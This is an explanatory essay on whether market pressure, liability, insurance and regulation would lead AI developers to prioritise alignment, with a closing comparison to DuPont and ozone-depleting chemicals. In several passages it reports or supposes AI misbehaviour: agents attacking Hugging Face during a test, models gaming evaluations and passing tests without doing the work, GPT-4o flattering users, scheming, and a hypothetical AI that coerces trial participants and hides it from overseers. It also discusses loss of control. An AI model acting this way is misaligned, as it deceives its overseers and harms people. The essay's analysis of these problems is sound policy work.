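# Commercial incentives and alignment: what moves an AI company's leaders, and what could be enforced

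## The question, and how an AI company decides about safety

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. The companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier developers, do much of this work and largely decide when a model is safe enough to sell. Economists, lawyers and AI researchers disagree about whether the prospect of lost sales, fines, lawsuits or a refused licence would make the people who run these companies take alignment failures more seriously in those decisions.

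In April 2023, Yann LeCun and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on Twitter about AI systems smarter than people. LeCun, a Turing Award winner, was then Meta's chief AI scientist. Yudkowsky is a researcher who has long warned that such systems would probably kill everyone. LeCun compared them to corporations, which can already do more than any one person and which societies keep in line through corporate law. Yudkowsky replied that human abilities combine poorly, and that he doubted whether all of Meta's employees together could outdo the mathematician John von Neumann in every respect. In posts from the same days, LeCun also wrote that nobody had a credible design for such a system yet, and that at worst engineers would fail to make it safe and so would not deploy it. He repeated the point to the BBC later that year, saying "if you realize it's not safe you just don't build it" (Digital Trends, *AI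 pioneer says fears of existential threat are overblown*).

One reader of the exchange pointed out that "there is no threat" and "we will see the threat and stop" are different claims. The second depends on how much warning a company gets and how reliably a company like Meta would act on it. The reader thought technical experts should mainly debate the amount of warning, because the wider intellectual world, as far as the reader could tell, already doubted LeCun's assurance that companies would definitely stop. Another reader wondered whether Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, simply did not know what his chief scientist was saying. If Zuckerberg was clever, interested in technology, invested in a good future and aware of the risks of very capable AI, the reader reasoned, he ought to be worried. Somebody replied that the weak assumption was that he was aware of the risks,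 because a scientist he trusted held mild views, while the people with alarming views were, to him, strangers without credentials.

That answer applies well beyond Meta. Few chief executives can check a technical argument about alignment themselves, so they have to choose whom to believe.

### How training works, and how it can miss

Developers build a model in stages, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts. During pretraining they run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through a neural network. Each time the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model that has broad knowledge but isn't tailored to any particular task.

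Post-training then shapes the base model for use. Developers may train it further on chosen examples or use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model towards outputs that earn a higher score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score reflects which outputs people prefer. In the automatic version, used mainly for mathematics and programming, software checks whether an answer is correct or code works. The training loop is the repeated cycle of producing output, scoring it and adjusting the model. People can enter this loop at several points, so a law requiring "a human in the training loop" could mean several different things.

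Every score stands in for something that somebody wanted, but a high score doesn't guarantee that they got it. People may prefer an answer that flatters them, and a program may pass its tests without solving the problem the tests were supposed to represent. Checking afterwards is also difficult because models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Developers also use AI systems to supervise other AI systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which has more than 100 contributors from companies, governments and universities, warns that staff may struggle to verify this oversight.

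*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that nobody can observe an intention directly, and that "intended" may refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or a result the user would have endorsed later. If people infer misalignment from any bad outcome, the term explains every failure and no one can test it. The paper proposes defining the target beforehand. A regulator who wants to punish a failure of alignment also needs a target defined in advance, because otherwise the company can dispute what its model was supposed to do.

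When an AI failure hurts only the buyer, as when a firm's coding assistant writes broken software, the buyer can complain or switch to a rival. Other failures harm people who bought nothing. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, gives the example of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026 during a test in which it had no part. In September, OpenAI disclosed six more cases of unexpected, concerning or unauthorised behaviour by its models and promised regular reports, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI "misalignment" incidents after Hugging Face breach* (2026).

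The most extreme case is what researchers call loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which reviewed evidence from before December 2025, judged that systems of that time lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas. Loss of control would harm nearly everyone, and few of those people would ever have had a contract with the developer.

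### Who decides, and what they come to believe

A board can formally remove a company's chief executive, but its actual power over him varies. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so its board cannot easily overrule him. In November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board used its full legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft had invested billions in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, but had no seat on the board. It offered to hire Altman and the staff who wanted to follow him, and within days he was back in his job.

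Some critics of the industry conclude from the episode that only profit-maximisers stay at the frontier. A company founded for the sake of safety, they reason, still needs the most capable models, both to understand them and to attract researchers who want to work on them. Developing such a model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. That money comes from large technology companies and investors, who could put it elsewhere. They will hesitate to back a developer that might shelve an expensive model to protect the public when its legal liability doesn't require it to. So the leaders must behave as profit-maximisers whatever they privately believe, or a better-funded rival will take their place.

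Even people who accept this argument can dispute how far it goes. They concede that much safety research also improves the product, since customers like models that are predictable and follow instructions. They expect safety and profit to conflict when being first is worth so much that a riskier release is profitable, and above all when someone proposes a rule that would bind the company from outside. The premise about leverage also fits some companies better than others. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in 2024, though critics reply that it had leverage in 2023 without any seat. Meta has a large advertising business, and its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, has voting control, so outside suppliers of computing power have much less hold over it. If Zuckerberg took the risk seriously, he could afford to act on it, which makes his choice of advisers matter more.

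Senior researchers have influence because they tell the leadership which dangers are real and because they can leave for a competitor, taking scarce knowledge with them. They also often own shares or stock options in the company whose products they are judging. Several readers of the 2023 exchange cited Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to make a man understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it. On this account, people can be biased without lying, because a person with a stake looks harder for flaws in unwelcome arguments, and more thought may only produce better excuses. Policy staff can similarly avoid proposals they expect their employer to dislike before anyone tells them to.

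Pay explains less than this suggests, though. A psychologist commenting on *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, an online summary of LeCun's position, raised the possibility of motivated reasoning but noted that many other leading researchers and chief executives had voiced serious concern about extinction despite having as much to lose. LeCun has also kept his technical opinions since changing jobs. Brown University (2026) reported that by April 2026 he was executive chairman of a start-up, AMI Labs, and was still arguing for systems that can predict the consequences of their actions. He now has a commercial interest in that alternative, so the change of employer does not show whether the belief or the interest came first.

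### How a risk becomes a business matter

A danger to the public reaches a company's accounts by four main routes.

- **Lost customers.** Buyers leave, or never sign up, because they do not trust the product. The Singapore Consensus lists worries about reliability and security among the leading obstacles to the adoption of AI agents, which are systems that act on a user's behalf.
- **Fines.** A regulator penalises the company for breaking a rule. It needs evidence of the breach, and the company may treat a small fine as a running cost.
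- **Damages.** Somebody whom the system has harmed sues. The victim has to show what happened inside a model that the company controls.
- **Refused permission.** An authority withholds a licence, blocks a release or orders a model off the market. This can happen before anyone is hurt, whereas damages come afterwards.

Regulatory exposure is the revenue or permission to operate that a company could lose because of a rule or its enforcement. Leaders who see it coming can pay for a solution by hiring alignment researchers, devoting computing power to testing, or delaying a model. They can also meet the wording of a requirement without changing their decisions, or they can oppose the rule. A large company can do all of these at once, in different departments.

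Compliance on paper is the hardest kind for an outsider to recognise. In 2025 twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which list the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Most such commitments remained voluntary, and the managers who write a voluntary framework can rewrite it. Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, sees a related problem in the companies' vocabulary. Anthropic has a "constitution" for its models and Meta has used the word "oversight". In remarks quoted in the law school's *Aziz Huq explores issues of AI alignment*, he argues that both terms suggest accountability to the public, but that the companies lack the public mechanisms that normally go with them. He adds that the companies may be quite sincere.

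### Four views of what would work

**The market already rewards alignment.** An AI system that ignores instructions is a bad product, so a company that wants revenue will try to fix it. This view gets its optimism from LeCun, who compares worrying about superhuman AI today to worrying about the safety of turbojets in 1920. Engineers made aircraft reliable by building them, finding the faults and improving the design, and he expects the same of AI. He thinks it will be hard, and that mistakes may hurt some people without wiping out humanity.

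Formal models partly support the commercial part of the argument. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) modelled one company that provides a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. Competition generally pushed the product firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. But the provider could invest too little, because it did not collect the full value of its own safety work.

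Pinter's model concerns firms that hand computing capacity to an AI agent. The agent has capacity A and diverts an amount b to an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without doing the work. It chooses b to maximise

m(X) · Π(A − b) + f(b)

Here Π is the firm's profit from the useful work that remains, and f is the score the agent earns from the unauthorised task. X is the total diversion across all firms. The probability q of a common loss that leaves only a fraction ρ of output rises with X. The expected share of profit that people keep is m(X) = 1 − q + ρq. The agent diverts capacity until one more unit would reduce expected profit by as much as it raises the score.

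Prices counteract diversion. When agents do less useful work, firms want fewer workers, so wages fall and each remaining unit of useful work becomes more profitable. This strengthens the agent's incentive to do useful work. The common loss weakens that incentive because it reduces profit without changing the agent's score. An economy can then settle at either low or high diversion. Each investor also takes the common risk as given, so in the one-sector version firms can build more AI capacity than is good for people as a whole.

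Pinter asked leading language models for plausible values, and their central answers implied low diversion and little amplification from the common risk. He calls the exercise exploratory, and AI systems' estimates of AI misbehaviour deserve little weight. His model also assumes that the agent cares about the firm's profit. If it did not, prices would not influence its behaviour.

**Rules can make leaders care.** Supporters of this view think most executives respond to costs like anyone else, and that those costs now fall on the wrong parties. The Singapore Consensus says that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the pace of development can push companies to put speed before risk management. A common rule would relieve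 some of that pressure, because a careful company would no longer lose ground to a careless one. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs that report, says in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that countries also each want the other to follow some rules, as happened with nuclear weapons. He thinks the ability to manage risks is falling behind AI capabilities, and that this leaves the matter to policymakers.

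**Companies threatened by a rule will lobby.** The critics who say that only profit-maximisers survive expect such a company to spend money fighting the rule. Its leaders may think they know best, compliance is expensive, and freedom from constraint is sometimes very profitable. If the rule looks unavoidable, the critics expect the company to try to shape it to suit its own technology or burden smaller rivals. On this view, even a published safety framework serves a political purpose, because it persuades legislators that somebody is already dealing with the problem. The critics therefore want the public to read an AI developer's policy papers as it would any other industry's.

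LeCun has made a version of this charge from the opposite side. Futurism reported that, while at Meta, he accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying" and said that the greater danger was a few companies seizing control of AI. A developer's support for regulation therefore does not by itself show whether it fears the technology or its competitors. The content of the rule is better evidence, particularly whether it would burden the company proposing it.

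**Only outside authority to stop development is enough.** Yudkowsky, who called in 2023 for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, rejects the comparison with aircraft. Engineers learned from crashes because people survived to investigate them. LeCun used the example of turbojets in TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, to which an editor added a note that trial and error killed thousands of passengers. If an alignment failure could cause permanent loss of control, there might be no second attempt. Fines and damages would then be useless as a deterrent, because they come after the harm and can take no more than the company owns. One reader in 2023 imagined a button with an even chance of multiplying a corporation's revenue by ten or destroying the Earth. He thought a corporation would press it, and that no later reform of corporate law could help.

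A rule to stop development needs somebody to apply it. Even turning the companies' own frameworks into law would require a neutral body to test whether developers had complied, with legal power to shut down a model, cancel a release or halt training. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, a 2023 conversation with the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng, LeCun accepted regulation of products that reach the public but opposed regulation of research and development. Regulating at the product stage is early enough for someone who expects a dangerous system to reveal itself gradually, but too late for someone who fears a model that behaves well under test or does damage inside the company before any release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says governments face an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may impose measures that fail or do harm, while waiting for conclusive evidence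 may leave the public exposed.

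## When safety pays: customers, liability and insurance

A business that puts an AI chatbot in front of its customers suffers when the chatbot makes mistakes. If a travel agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation is damaged, so it has a reason to pay more for a safer chatbot. Tsoy uses this example in his model of an AI provider and the competing firms that buy from it, which he uses to study how much safety work results from the firms' willingness to pay.

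### What the provider and its customers will spend

The companies in Tsoy's model move in a fixed order:

1. The provider enters the market and decides how much to spend on safety training.
2. Each product firm bargains with the provider over its fee for access.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training of its own to add.
4. The firms decide how much to produce and compete for buyers.

Everyone anticipates the later steps, so Tsoy solves the problem backwards from the fourth. In the basic version, only the product firms pay for accidents. The provider faces no liability and has no reputation to lose, so it cares about safety only because it can charge more for a safer model.

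In simplified form, a firm's cost per unit of output is

c = a + b/n^β

Here n is the amount of safety training data, and a is the cost that would remain even with a perfectly trained model. The second term is the avoidable cost of accidents. Its size depends on b, and β sets how fast it shrinks as n grows. For example, if b = 0.2 and β = 0.5, the avoidable cost is 0.02 with 100 training examples and 0.01 with 400. Each halving takes four times as much data, so the next would take 1,600 examples.

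A firm keeps adding data until the next example costs as much as it saves. If A is the profit the firm loses when c rises by one unit, and λ is the price of an example, it stops at

n = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

With the same numbers, a firm stops at 100 examples when A is 10,000 times λ, and at 400 when A is 80,000 times λ. The firm therefore needs eight times as much at stake before it will halve the avoidable cost.

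Both the provider and its customers can supply the data. The provider's examples fit any one firm's task less well than the firm's own, but they help every customer at once. Firms count the provider's contribution towards their own target, so when the provider does more, they do less. The provider's extra spending therefore saves its customers money without raising total safety, until its contribution alone exceeds what a firm would have wanted.

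The provider may also spend too little. Suppose extra safety work would save its customers 10, and bargaining gives the provider half of any saving. The provider will spend at most 5, so work costing 7 doesn't get done, even though it would leave the provider and its customers 3 better off together. The customers would collectively be willing to make up the difference, but they don't because each negotiates its fee separately. The provider invests more under a flat subscription than when it charges for each chunk of text the model processes, because usage charges make firms produce less. It also invests more when it has more customers, since one round of safety training then earns a return from all of them.

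Tsoy models ordinary errors, such as toxic language or unqualified advice, which become predictably rarer as training data increase. He explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. He also assumes that somebody charges the product firm for its accidents. If an AI system harms strangers and nobody makes the firm pay, c does not include that harm. His results therefore do not support the idea that customers would make a developer guard against loss of control.

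### When a minimum standard helps

A regulator could require a minimum level of safety from the finished products. In Tsoy's model, which assumes perfect enforcement, this has no effect if firms already exceed the minimum. If they don't, they add data until they comply, and the provider invests at least as much as before. A minimum for the provider's own model never reduces total safety, though firms may cut back in response. A moderate minimum can raise the industry's profit, because it makes the provider do work that its customers wanted but couldn't organise. Very strict standards reduce profits until firms give up on the technology or the provider leaves the market.

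Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, reach a less comfortable result. In the simplest version of their model, a provider develops a technology to safety level s₀ and one product firm then raises it to s₁. Revenue grows with s₁, and each company's cost is the square of the improvement it makes. If they split the revenue equally, their profits are

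provider: ½s₁ − s₀²

product firm: ½s₁ − (s₁ − s₀)²

Without regulation, the provider and the product firm each contribute 0.25, and the product reaches a safety level of 0.5. Suppose a regulator requires the product firm to reach 0.49, slightly below that level. The provider can then contribute nothing, because the firm must supply the full 0.49 itself to comply and will still earn a tiny profit.

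| Rule | Provider's contribution | Final safety | Provider's profit | Product firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Product must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Provider must reach 0.5, product must reach 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

In this version of the model, some weak standard backfires whenever the two companies share the revenue. A standard that binds both companies can double safety and make both richer. They wouldn't reach this outcome by agreement, because once the provider had contributed, the product firm would gain by cutting its own contribution. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

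Tsoy attributes the disagreement to Laufer and colleagues' simplified costs and to their not modelling competition and bargaining directly. The timing of the contract also seems important. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies agree on the split before the provider invests, so a provider that neglects safety keeps its share. In Tsoy's model, the provider invests first and negotiates afterwards, so neglect lowers its fee. A regulator who binds only the businesses that use AI is relying on Tsoy's model being right.

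### Does alignment sell?

The view that the market already rewards alignment looks strongest for AI agents sold to businesses, because businesses don't want an agent to leak personal data or rig tests so that faulty code passes. Some people in the field think unreliable behaviour is already the main obstacle to selling such agents.

Sceptics reply that a cheaper or more capable model usually brings in more money than a better-aligned one. They especially doubt that customers will pay for research into scheming, in which a model conceals its aims from the people overseeing it, and expect companies to cut such research early if investors become less generous. The optimists answer that nobody would want a scheming agent handling their accounts, and that companies have already worked so hard on performance that an extra dollar may achieve more if spent on alignment. The optimists' argument seems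 plausible for faults that a buyer would eventually discover, but less so for faults that might stay hidden until the system was much more powerful.

Consumers may reward flattery rather than safety. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and it started flattering users and endorsing their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI later said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. People who tried the update before its full release seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update. It began withdrawing it three days later, after users complained.

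Customer approval contributed to the problem here, because OpenAI relied on it both in training the model and in deciding to release it. OpenAI then withdrew the update within days because customers complained. But flattery on this scale was easy to notice and to post about on social media. Users are much less likely to complain about a fault they enjoy or can't see.

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) studied which problems companies publish research on. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, written between January 2020 and March 2025 at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six US universities. They used an OpenAI model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. They also searched titles and abstracts for terms related to risky settings, such as medicine and finance, and to risks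 such as misinformation and persuasion. When a paper had authors from several institutions, they gave each institution partial credit.

Safety and reliability accounted for 16% of company papers and 12% of university papers. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Only about 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with risky settings and effects. Six company papers covered behavioural problems such as flattery and persuasion, and no paper from either group covered addiction to chatbots or the relationships people form with them.

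Companies seem to study the problems their customers notice. Universities published 53 papers on misinformation, and the companies published 8. On accuracy, which includes invented facts and coding errors, universities published 28 and the companies 24, even though universities published more than twice as many papers overall.

Profit is probably not the whole explanation. The universities' own share was only 6%, perhaps partly because outsiders can't get data on how people use commercial systems. Strauss and colleagues also blame the influence of researchers who worry about human extinction. A count of papers can't separate that influence from commercial pressure, and it doesn't measure spending. A company could be doing plenty of work on medical errors but not publishing it, because the findings could be used against it in a lawsuit.

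### Who pays for the harm

The victim of an AI accident may be able to sue even without a contract with the developer. *A Legal Risk Taxonomy for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that negligence law covers harm for which someone should pay even though nobody broke a contract or committed a crime. Courts can award compensatory damages, which aim to restore victims to their earlier position. Some also award punitive damages against malicious, reckless or fraudulent defendants, to punish them and deter others.

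The victim generally has to prove that the company owed a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Each of these is harder to prove with AI. One company may have trained the model, another adapted it and someone else written the instruction that led to the injury. The companies hold the logs that the victim might need to show what went wrong. It is also hard to say what reasonable care would have been when nobody knows how to make the most capable systems reliable. A developer that did roughly what its competitors do may have a good defence.

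Under strict liability, a victim would have to show that the system caused the harm but not that the company was careless, so even a careful company would have to pay. The law professor Gabriel Weil favours this approach in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) because negligence law rewards companies only for adopting well-established precautions. A company that must pay for every accident its system causes also has a reason to invent new precautions.

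Even strict liability doesn't cover some harms, because the chain of cause and effect is too long. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, imagines a developer that publishes details of its model and so helps slower rivals to catch up. If the leading companies then hurry and one of them releases something dangerous, no court would hold the first developer responsible.

How the law divides liability between companies that do business with each other matters less. Tsoy found that moving part of the existing liability from product firms to the provider left safety investment unchanged, because the provider charged higher fees. Making companies pay for harms that had cost them nothing can increase investment if safety work can prevent most of those harms. Otherwise, the new liability mainly reduces profits, and the companies have less reason to invest in anything.

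Another problem is that a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected loss to the world is $10 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $1 billion, so it would refuse to spend $2 billion on a precaution that eliminated the risk. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof".

### Punitive damages for near misses

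Weil proposes making companies pay for catastrophes that nearly happened. He imagines an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million in compensatory damages. The court also finds that deploying such a system carried a 0.2% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive another $20 million in punitive damages.

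US courts could not easily do this today. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, an online summary of his case, Weil says current law requires provable negligence and greatly limits punitive damages. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and judges dislike awards that are a large multiple of the compensation, which in his example is a multiple of 200. He argues that state courts can change these doctrines, and that legislatures could do it sooner and more clearly.

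It's also hard to see how a jury would arrive at 0.2%. If it chose 0.4% instead, the company would owe another $2 billion. Weil accepts that the estimate is difficult but says that every safety policy needs one, at least implicitly, and that a jury will have an actual failure to examine. This is a fair reply to people who prefer regulation, but it is less reassuring to a company whose survival depends on a small difference in the estimate.

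The award in the example is also correct only if every such deployment leads to a successful lawsuit. If only one in ten did, the court would have to award $20 billion each time to give the company the same incentive, and the company might again be unable to pay.

Weil is most worried by the objection that there may be no near misses. If developers expect a dangerous system either to behave well or to fail catastrophically, they have little reason to fear a lawsuit over a smaller failure. Worse, companies could respond to liability by eliminating small, visible failures without reducing the large risk. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agreed that this was a danger. He would have courts give most weight to kinds of small harm that companies can prevent only by also reducing the catastrophic risk. Identifying those harms requires a good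 understanding of why systems fail, which alignment researchers are still trying to achieve.

Other scholars, including Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, would use liability mainly to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. They worry that liability law develops too slowly and that reckless developers will ignore it. Weil concedes that companies could move abroad, that governments are often immune and that liability won't lead companies to fund safety research whose benefits everyone shares. He would subsidise that research separately.

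### When insurers reduce risk

For developers that underestimate the danger, Weil proposes compulsory liability insurance, with requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that couldn't find an affordable policy, or persuade investors to put up enough capital instead, couldn't deploy its system. The insurer would in effect decide whether to license it. Weil was still making this case in February 2026, when he was due to speak at Harvard (2026).

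Insurance can also make companies careless, because somebody else pays for their accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examines when insurers do enough to outweigh this effect. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has an interest in the answer, although the company did not fund the paper.

Insurers can inspect customers, charge them more for bad practice, make them bear part of each loss or refuse to cover them. They can also pay for research that no single customer would fund. American car insurers jointly set up an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash. But insurers have underpriced risks to win business, and some have encouraged customers to meet safety requirements only on paper or to hide information that might be used against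 them in court.

Trout expects insurers to help most where other pressures are weak. Customers already punish companies for defective products, so he sees little for insurers to add there. He sees a larger role for them in rare, large accidents that hurt outsiders. Managers are judged on this quarter's results and may have left before such an accident happens, whereas a premium makes the company pay for the risk now. Studies of environmental damage found that companies with too few assets to cover their liabilities took less care, and that compulsory insurance could reduce this problem. The insurance has to be compulsory because no company wants to insure against a loss it could escape through bankruptcy.

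But he doubts that this would do much for the largest AI developers. Even companies that combine several large policies seem to get no more than about $20 billion of cover, and the biggest developers control far more than that. He thinks other problems matter more for them, including the race for market share, overconfident founders and the temptation to let competitors pay for safety research. He also mentions the industry's shared reputation, since the public might turn against every developer after one AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the American nuclear accident of 1979.

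Existing policies cover the small risks better than the large ones. In late 2025, brokers expected ordinary business policies to pay for most of the AI failures seen until then, such as invented facts and copyright violations, even though few policies mentioned AI. But as losses grew, more insurers were adding AI exclusions to their contracts, and Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI in general-liability policies from January 2026. Policies also exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they limit the payment for any single claim. Excluding a risk protects the insurer, but it makes other people safer only if the developer changes its behaviour to get the cover back.

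Trout thinks a broad requirement to buy AI insurance would mostly produce shallow policies for routine accidents. He would require developers to insure only against catastrophes, through one specialised insurer that the major developers would ideally own together. Joint ownership would give them a reason to inspect one another and share the cost of safety research. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owns.

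Trout and Weil disagree about who should bear the largest losses. Trout has argued for strict but limited liability for a narrow class of catastrophes, much as the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited what American nuclear operators could owe. Weil thinks a limit made more sense for nuclear power, because regulators know how to make a reactor safe. Nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe, so he wants developers to keep bearing the extreme risks.

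Both accept that nobody can collect damages after the worst outcomes, and both hope that preventing smaller disasters will also prevent the worst ones. In Trout's version, a developer trying to lower its insurance premium would also fix some of the faults that could lead to an uninsurable catastrophe. But if the worst failures have different causes, the developer could earn the lower premium and be just as likely to cause a catastrophe.

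## DuPont and the tobacco companies: two earlier responses to threatened regulation

Weil and Trout predict how AI developers would respond to costs that most of them don't yet face. Two older industries did face such costs. DuPont, an American chemical company, eventually supported a treaty against one of its own products. The American cigarette companies spent decades denying that their products killed people. Both industries paid for scientific research, so research funding alone isn't enough to distinguish their responses.

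### DuPont's promise

DuPont was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which it sold under the name Freon. CFCs were cheap, non-toxic and non-flammable, and manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosol cans and foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine there. Chlorine acts as a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. The ozone layer protects people from ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer.

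A DuPont vice-president, Raymond McCarthy, told Congress that year that the idea was speculation, according to Multinational Monitor (1990), a magazine critical of the company. But DuPont also promised, in Congress and in newspaper advertisements, to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. Smith (1998), who analysed the ethics of DuPont's strategy, thinks the promise gave the company credibility and slowed the move towards a ban. DuPont itself decided what counted as reputable, and nobody could enforce the promise.

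DuPont spent an average of $1 million a year on atmospheric science from 1972 to 1982. It pooled funds with other producers to pay for peer-reviewed research on whether CFCs did any harm. Meanwhile, it told Congress and regulators that they could safely wait two or three years for the results (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). It also warned that industries connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans.

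Consumers reacted before the federal government did. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its aerosols, and other large consumer-goods companies did the same. Oregon banned CFC aerosols. The National Academy of Sciences upheld Molina and Rowland's conclusions in 1976, according to a later Clinton White House account, and in 1978 the US government banned non-essential aerosols containing CFCs. Smith estimates that DuPont lost a third of its CFC business. Its European competitors kept selling CFCs for aerosols because their governments rejected the American approach. American producers then had too much factory capacity, and for more than a decade they couldn't raise prices faster than inflation.

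When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed in 1980 to extend the rules to other uses, DuPont helped found a trade association, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to resist the proposal.

### When DuPont paid for substitutes

Atmospheric research could show whether CFCs did harm, but refrigerator makers couldn't give them up without a substitute. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, and Smith disagree about how much DuPont spent in the 1970s on finding substitutes. In both sets of figures, though, spending fell when the threat of regulation receded and rose when it returned.

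| Period | Pressure from governments | DuPont's spending on substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–79 | Hearings and state bills, then the US aerosol ban | $3–4 million a year (Smith), or about $70 million in the second half of the decade (Falkner) |
| Early 1980s | Little, under President Reagan | Nothing (Smith) |
| 1985–86 | Growing, after the discovery of the ozone hole | $5 million (Smith) |
| 1988 | Treaty signed the year before | More than $30 million (Falkner) |
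| 1989 | Talks on deeper cuts | More than $45 million (Falkner) |

Smith's figure for the 1970s, based on a Harvard Business School case study, would total roughly $20 million. Falkner's $70 million may be too high, because he cites the trade press of 1988 and 1989, when DuPont had reason to advertise its record.

Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, explained that the company stopped working on substitutes because they cost more than CFCs and could never compete. Customers wouldn't pay extra to protect an ozone layer that everyone shared. The scientific case also looked weaker at the time. In 1982 and 1983 the National Academy of Sciences cut its forecast of ozone loss to 2–4%, from a much higher figure. We therefore can't fully separate the effect of regulation from the effect of science by looking at the dates, because both pressures eased and later returned together.

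In 1985 British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica, which nobody had predicted. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, modelled the growth in CFC production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. That September DuPont called for a worldwide limit on emissions. Joseph Glas, who ran the Freon division, wrote in DuPont's position statement that neither the market nor regulation had given companies enough incentive to start selling substitutes. He thought this would take about five years with the right incentives.

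Some historians infer that the problem of replacing CFCs was nearly solved before governments acted. Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, notes that DuPont had identified the leading substitute, HFC-134a, in 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980. Dugoua (2025), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, disputes that substitutes were readily available. An earlier version of the paper compared CFC substitutes with molecules that had similar uses but no connection to ozone. After governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, patents on the substitutes rose by 400% relative to the comparison group, and scientific articles by 500%. The comparison accounts for general growth in chemical research, but by itself it doesn't separate the treaty's effect from that of the alarming new ozone measurements, which arrived at nearly the same time.

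Both sides may be right about different stages of the work. In 1976 DuPont knew which molecule it wanted, but it still had to test it for toxicity and build factories, and its customers had to redesign their equipment. DuPont had little reason to pay for any of that while CFCs remained cheap and legal.

### Why DuPont changed its position

The Montreal Protocol required countries to halve CFC production by about the end of the century. Smith portrays DuPont as pressing for faster cuts between 1986 and 1988. Maxwell and Briscoe say that DuPont accepted the treaty partly because the alternative was a stricter American law, and that it would have preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years. Events in early 1988 fit their account better. Three senators reminded the company of its old promise, and in early March Heckert replied that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts.

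Three weeks later DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely. An international scientific panel had just reported that ozone had fallen by as much as 3% since 1969 over populated parts of the United States and Europe. DuPont's officials said this finding, not the senators' letter, had changed their minds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. The announcement gave no date for the end of production, but Glas wrote in *Du Pont's position on CFCs* that the company aimed to complete the phase-out by the turn of the century.

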